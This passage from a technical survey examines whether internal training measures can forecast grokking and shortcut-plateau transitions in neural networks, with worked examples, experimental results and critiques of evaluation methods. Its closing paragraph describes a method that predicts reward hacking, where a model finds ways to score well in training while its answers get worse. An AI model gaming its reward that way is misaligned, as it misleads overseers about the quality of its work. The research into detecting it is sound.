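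The running example avoids this problem because the experimenter chose the ten core bits. Hindsight can still affect which threshold and runs researchers choose and when they score the forecast. For example, Lin and Wang analysed only runs with a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs, a sharp rise in test accuracy and a high final score. Of the 1,000 parity-matching runs, 105 met these conditions, and Lin and Wang used the first 30. This selection is sensible for studying plateaus, but it excludes the failed runs needed to measure how often an alarm would be false.

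Barez and colleagues raise a similar concern about the local learning coefficient, which measures, roughly, how flat the loss landscape is around a network's current weights. It changes at about the same time as known structures form in transformers, but researchers matched the changes to those events after training and have not yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, report a retrospective prediction and a forecast. They write that their theory correctly predicts no delay in 15 runs on sparse parity, because the weights were larger at the end of training than when the network had memorised its examples. That comparison requires the final weights, so nobody could have made it beforehand. The forecast, made at the moment of memorisation, estimates how long the delay will last. Its average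 error was 34.6% over 60 random seeds.

### Forecasting the flip from two readings

The simplified XOR neuron of LaBonte and Muthukumar gives a threshold that one can calculate in advance. At $q = 0.9$, its cue weight settles at $\sqrt{\log 9} \approx 1.48$, and the minority predictions flip when the core weight reaches the same value. Suppose the core weight is 0.010 at step 100 and 0.020 at step 150. (These readings are invented.) If it keeps doubling every 50 steps, it needs

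$$\log_2\frac{1.48}{0.020} \approx 6.2$$

more doublings, which take about 310 steps. The forecast is step 460.

A 20% error in the doubling time moves this date by about 62 steps, and a small measurement error can cause an error that large. If the second reading were 0.0178 instead of 0.020, the estimated doubling time would be 60 steps instead of 50. The longer doubling time and lower starting point would together move the forecast to step 533. Errors in the threshold matter less, since doubling the threshold would delay the crossing by only one doubling time, or 50 steps.

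The loss would give a later warning. At step 150, the core feature contributes only 0.03 to the margin and lowers the loss by about 0.005 nats. Even averaged over 10,000 examples, this drop would be detectable only once the core margin reached about 0.1, around step 240. The internal measure therefore gives about 90 steps' more warning, but the loss alone would still give about 220 steps' notice. Minority accuracy gives no notice in this simple model, because every minority prediction flips at the same moment.

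The largest source of error is the assumption about how the core feature grows. The table shows three growth laws applied to the same two readings.

| Speed of growth | Expected reading at step 175 | Predicted crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.025 | Step 7,450 |
| Proportional to current size | 0.028 | Step 460 |
| Proportional to the square of current size | 0.040 | Step 199 |

All three laws are plausible. Relevant weights in sparse parity initially drift at a roughly constant speed, the simplified XOR neuron grows exponentially, and the filters in Deng and colleagues' convolutional network grow at a rate proportional to the square of their alignment. A third reading at step 175 could distinguish these laws if the measurement error is only a few per cent, but the growth law may change later in the run.

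The cue may also weaken after the forecast, as it did in some of LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations. Suppose the cue weight halves just after step 150, which also halves the level the core weight has to reach. If the core weight keeps growing at the same rate, the crossing comes one doubling earlier, at step 410. But in the simplified neuron, the output weight equals the cue weight, so halving the cue weight also slows the core feature's growth to a little over half its previous rate, and the crossing moves to about step 630.

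For the ten-bit core feature, nobody knows the right weight threshold in advance, because weight can build up on the core bits well before the network can compute the product. A forecaster would have to estimate the threshold from earlier runs and test it on new ones.

### When the usual measures give almost no notice

In parity matching, a network receives two numbers between 0 and 47 and decides whether they have the same parity (both even or both odd). Lin and Wang trained networks with four hidden layers on 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs. The networks fitted these examples early but then stayed at chance on new pairs for thousands of epochs.

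In four such runs, Lin and Wang computed measures that other researchers had developed for modular addition and sparse parity. Restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the entire plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs, or two evaluations, before the ordinary test loss did. Excluded loss kept falling during the plateau and rose again only near the change. Weight movement and the hidden layer's parity signal gave no useful warning either.

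How early a measure gives warning depends on the task. In modular addition, restricted loss began to fall during a phase of circuit formation that lasted about 8,000 epochs. In parity matching, the same kind of measure gave almost no useful warning, even though Lin and Wang knew the correct rule and could calculate exactly how much of it the output contained.

### Nudging the network during the plateau

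Lin and Wang did find an earlier change by disturbing the networks instead of only measuring them. They briefly altered the weight decay at many points on the plateau and recorded how this affected the time of generalisation:

1. They saved the complete training state at a chosen epoch, including the state of the optimiser and the random-number generator.
2. They started ten copies from it. For 500 epochs, five had a weight decay that was higher by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25, and five had one that was lower by the same amounts.
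3. They then restored the original weight decay and trained each copy until it reached a given test accuracy or epoch 40,000.
4. They repeated this every 25 epochs along the plateau.

The baseline weight decay for parity matching was 5.0, so even the strongest pulse changed it by only 5%.

In the run that the paper shows in detail, stronger weight-decay pulses before about epoch 5,000 did not reliably shift the time of generalisation further, or even in the expected direction. Between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, the effects became consistent. More weight decay made the network generalise earlier, less made it generalise later, and stronger pulses caused larger shifts. Test accuracy was still at chance and would not reach 90% for roughly another 4,000 epochs.

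Over 30 parity-matching runs, the relation between a pulse's size and its effect gradually became more linear. The overall size of the weights does not explain this, because it stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau and its changes barely correlated with changes in orderliness. Lin and Wang found the same development in 24 runs on sparse parity and 16 on modular addition. When they replaced weight decay with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the effects also became orderly, but only near the time of generalisation.

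They also tested whether the pulses led to different solutions. They took the original network and a pulsed copy at the point where each first reached 95% test accuracy, then measured the test loss along the straight line between their weights. After early pulses in parity matching, the line crossed a region of high loss, so the two networks had reached separate solutions. After late pulses, the loss barely rose along the line, and the pulse mainly changed when the network generalised.

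The method works poorly as an alarm because testing whether a pulse at epoch 5,000 has an orderly effect means waiting until the copies generalise, and by then the original network has usually generalised too. The method also takes a great deal of compute. The whole study used 70 runs and 239,260 copies, and the run described above needed 3,310 copies. If each of those 3,310 copies had stopped when it generalised, at about the same epoch as the original, together they would have trained for about 17 million epochs, roughly 1,800 times as long as the original run.

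In the experiment, small disturbances early in the plateau made generalisation come earlier or later, with no consistent pattern. If these shifts are large, it may be impossible to forecast the time of generalisation precisely at that stage with any measure. The same disturbances had regular effects later on, so the time should be easier to predict then.

### Scoring a forecast just before the event

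A second paper by Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, proposes a measure that does not require knowing what the network will learn. Spectral entropy describes how evenly the activity in the last hidden layer is spread over different directions:

$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $p_k$ is the share of the variance along the $k$-th principal direction. The entropy is 1 if all directions have equal variance and 0 if one direction has all of it. With 128 dimensions, a value of 0.609 corresponds to an even spread over about 19 directions.

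They trained transformers from ten random seeds on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the possible pairs. The networks generalised after 14,360 steps on average, while the entropy fell from about 0.78 to about 0.61. A marked fall, by more than 0.05 over five readings, came before generalisation in all ten runs, with an average lead of 1,020 steps. To forecast the remaining time from an earlier reading, they fitted the formula

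$$\Delta T = 245{,}000\,(\tilde H - 0.609)^{1.65}.$$

An entropy of 0.70 gives about 4,700 steps, and 0.65 gives about 1,260.

They tested the formula by fitting it to nine runs and predicting the tenth, holding out each run in turn. This properly separates fitting from testing, but the headline error of 3.2% comes from forecasts made one step before the network generalised. That error is about 460 steps, while a forecast of "now" would have been off by only one step.

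The paper also reports an average advance warning of about 12,000 steps, counted from when the forecast first comes within 20% of the true date. Someone following the run would not know when this had happened, and later forecasts could be less accurate without changing the count. The paper's prediction interval of plus or minus 6,000 steps is more informative. For a network that generalises around step 14,000, the full interval is almost as long as all the training before that point.

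Entropy probably does help forecast the remaining time. The formula explains about half of the variation, far more than the size of the weights does. Truong and colleagues did not compare the formula with the simplest alternative, the number of steps already trained, but they list the grokking times of five further runs with the same settings. A straight-line forecast from the step count would explain only about 12% of the variation in those runs, mainly because one run took more than twice as long as any other.

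The threshold is less convincing. It is 0.609, the average entropy at the moment of generalisation, so some networks must generalise before they reach it. In the ten main runs, entropy at that moment was as high as 0.654, and in the five further runs, three networks generalised while still above 0.609. This contradicts the paper's claim that every run crosses the threshold first.

Entropy also produced a false alarm. In a network without attention layers, trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell to 0.15, far below the threshold, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. On a task with permutations of five objects, the rule for detecting a marked fall gave advance warning in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute the missed warnings to the short training times on that task.

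They also mixed a tenth of another example's hidden activity into each example during training, which kept the entropy higher and delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps. The delay suggests that the fall in entropy is more than a by-product, although they acknowledge that the mixing may have affected training in other ways.

### Forecasts for new runs

A better test sets the alarm rule on one set of runs and then applies it to others, including some that never change. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tests a warning sign called the defect on two language-like tasks: Dyck, which uses strings of brackets, and SCAN, which involves turning short commands into action sequences. The sign appeared before grokking in 14 of the 15 Dyck runs that grokked and in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that did. However, only one run on each task failed to grok, far too few to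 estimate a false-alarm rate.

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) uses a more balanced set of new runs, five that grok and twelve that do not, and reports both lead time and the false-alarm rate. False alarms matter here because the warning score can also be high in runs that never grok. The alarm therefore requires a sustained relative rise instead of a fixed level. But with only twelve non-grokking runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22% (the 95% upper confidence limit) even if none of them had set off the alarm.

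The most demanding test is *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026). It starts from 466 existing grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. Many of these runs included interventions that changed the time of generalisation by a factor of up to about 100. These interventions make the test harder because they break the usual link between weight size and the outcome.

On seeds held back from fitting, a forecaster that combined several measures gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, with no "structural false alarms", as the paper calls them. The researchers then registered four predictions before training new networks, and all four came true. In these new runs the forecaster gave 18,000 steps' warning, above the minimum of 5,200 they had set. One of the new conditions held the weights at a size that was not in the data used to fit the forecaster.

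The success depended on the range of runs used to build the forecaster. When the researchers fitted it only to ordinary handwritten-digit runs and tested it on runs with interventions, an alarm based on weight size gave a median warning time of zero. The combined forecaster also failed once they limited false alarms to 5%. It relied on certain features to suppress false alarms, and the interventions disrupted them.

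Good results on held-out data did not always hold up in later tests. One label-free measure in the same work gave 34,200 steps of warning during validation, but the researchers rejected it after it set off false alarms in a later test with criteria fixed in advance. Researchers who try many measures on the same runs should expect some to look good by chance.

### When a network can compute the core feature but does not use it

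*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* also includes a set of networks that had built the complete structure for a task, but something blocked them from generalising. None of the forecasters worked on this set at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The blocked networks had stronger signs of progress than successful networks had before generalising, so raising the threshold would have removed correct alarms before false ones.

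Similarly, the hidden units of a network on a shortcut plateau may contain the core feature while the last layer keeps following the cue. For coloured digits at an agreement rate of 0.995, Kirichenko and colleagues reached 80.4% accuracy on the worst group by refitting the last layer. An alarm set at 75% on this measure would have gone off, although the network itself still got that group wrong at the end of training.

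LaBonte and Muthukumar note that last-layer refitting assumes a network has learned both features even if it mainly uses the cue. They call this assumption highly nontrivial and say it still lacks theoretical justification. Where it holds, refitting can repair the network. But because a network can learn the hard feature and still mainly use the cue, a high decoded correlation is poor evidence that the network will change its answers by itself.

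A run that ends on the plateau does not prove that a forecast of change was wrong, since longer training might have produced the change. At $q = 0.99$, for example, the core feature grows so slowly that it may not have had enough time. A forecast therefore needs a deadline, such as "the minority predictions will flip within 2,000 steps", so that a run can show whether it was wrong.

In the running example, the average group margins $M_{\text{maj}}$ and $M_{\text{min}}$ offer a way to reduce false alarms. The ratio

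$$s = \frac{M_{\text{maj}} + M_{\text{min}}}{M_{\text{maj}} - M_{\text{min}}}$$

compares the core feature's contribution to the output with the cue's. The average minority margin becomes positive when $s$ passes 1, so the threshold follows from the definition and needs no fitting. If the margins are 3.2 and −1.2, $s$ is about 0.45. A network whose ratio stops rising at 0.45 is unlikely to change soon, even if its decoded core correlation is 0.95.

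The ratio gives less lead time, because it cannot rise until the core feature affects the output, and by then the loss may already be falling. A forecaster could use the decoded correlation as an early sign that a change is possible and wait for the ratio to rise before predicting a date. Finding out how many false alarms this avoids would require testing it on runs that stay on the plateau as well as on runs that leave it.

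### Whether a change will come, and when

An internal measure can be good at predicting whether a network's behaviour will change but bad at predicting when, or the reverse, so the two kinds of forecast need separate tests. To test forecasts of whether behaviour will change, researchers need runs where it does and runs where it doesn't, and they have to count both missed changes and false alarms. To test forecasts of when it will change, they need to compare the average error with that of a simpler forecast and check how often the true time falls within the stated interval.

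In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, the warning sign at the slowest learning rate appears after only 4.4% of the time to grokking. If it appeared at step 1,000, the network would grok around step 23,000. This sign might help researchers decide whether to continue a run, but to predict when the network will grok, they would also need to know how the lead time varies between runs.

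For a shortcut plateau, the agreement rate and the supply of fresh data may be better than any internal measure at predicting whether behaviour will change at all. Internal measures are more useful in less clear cases, such as when the training set is limited or the cue is wrong on only 1% of examples.

When behaviour changes depends more on the individual run. In Barak and colleagues' runs on sparse parity, the starting weights determined much of the timing, and an early internal measurement could in principle detect this effect. Batch noise and the later behaviour of the shortcut cue limit the precision of such a forecast.

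Some forecasts for language models don't require identifying a mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Snell and colleagues that fine-tunes small models on a task, which makes a capability appear in weaker models than usual. Snell and colleagues use how this shift varies with the amount of fine-tuning data to predict whether the capability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much compute. They predict the scale at which a capability appears, not when it appears during a single training run.

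Another method in the survey forecasts reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well during training while the quality of its answers falls. It uses signals such as the reward model's uncertainty and the diversity of outputs. Given one case that leads to reward hacking and one that does not, it ranks the first as riskier 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anyone who wants to act on its warnings still has to choose a risk threshold and measure how many false alarms it produces.
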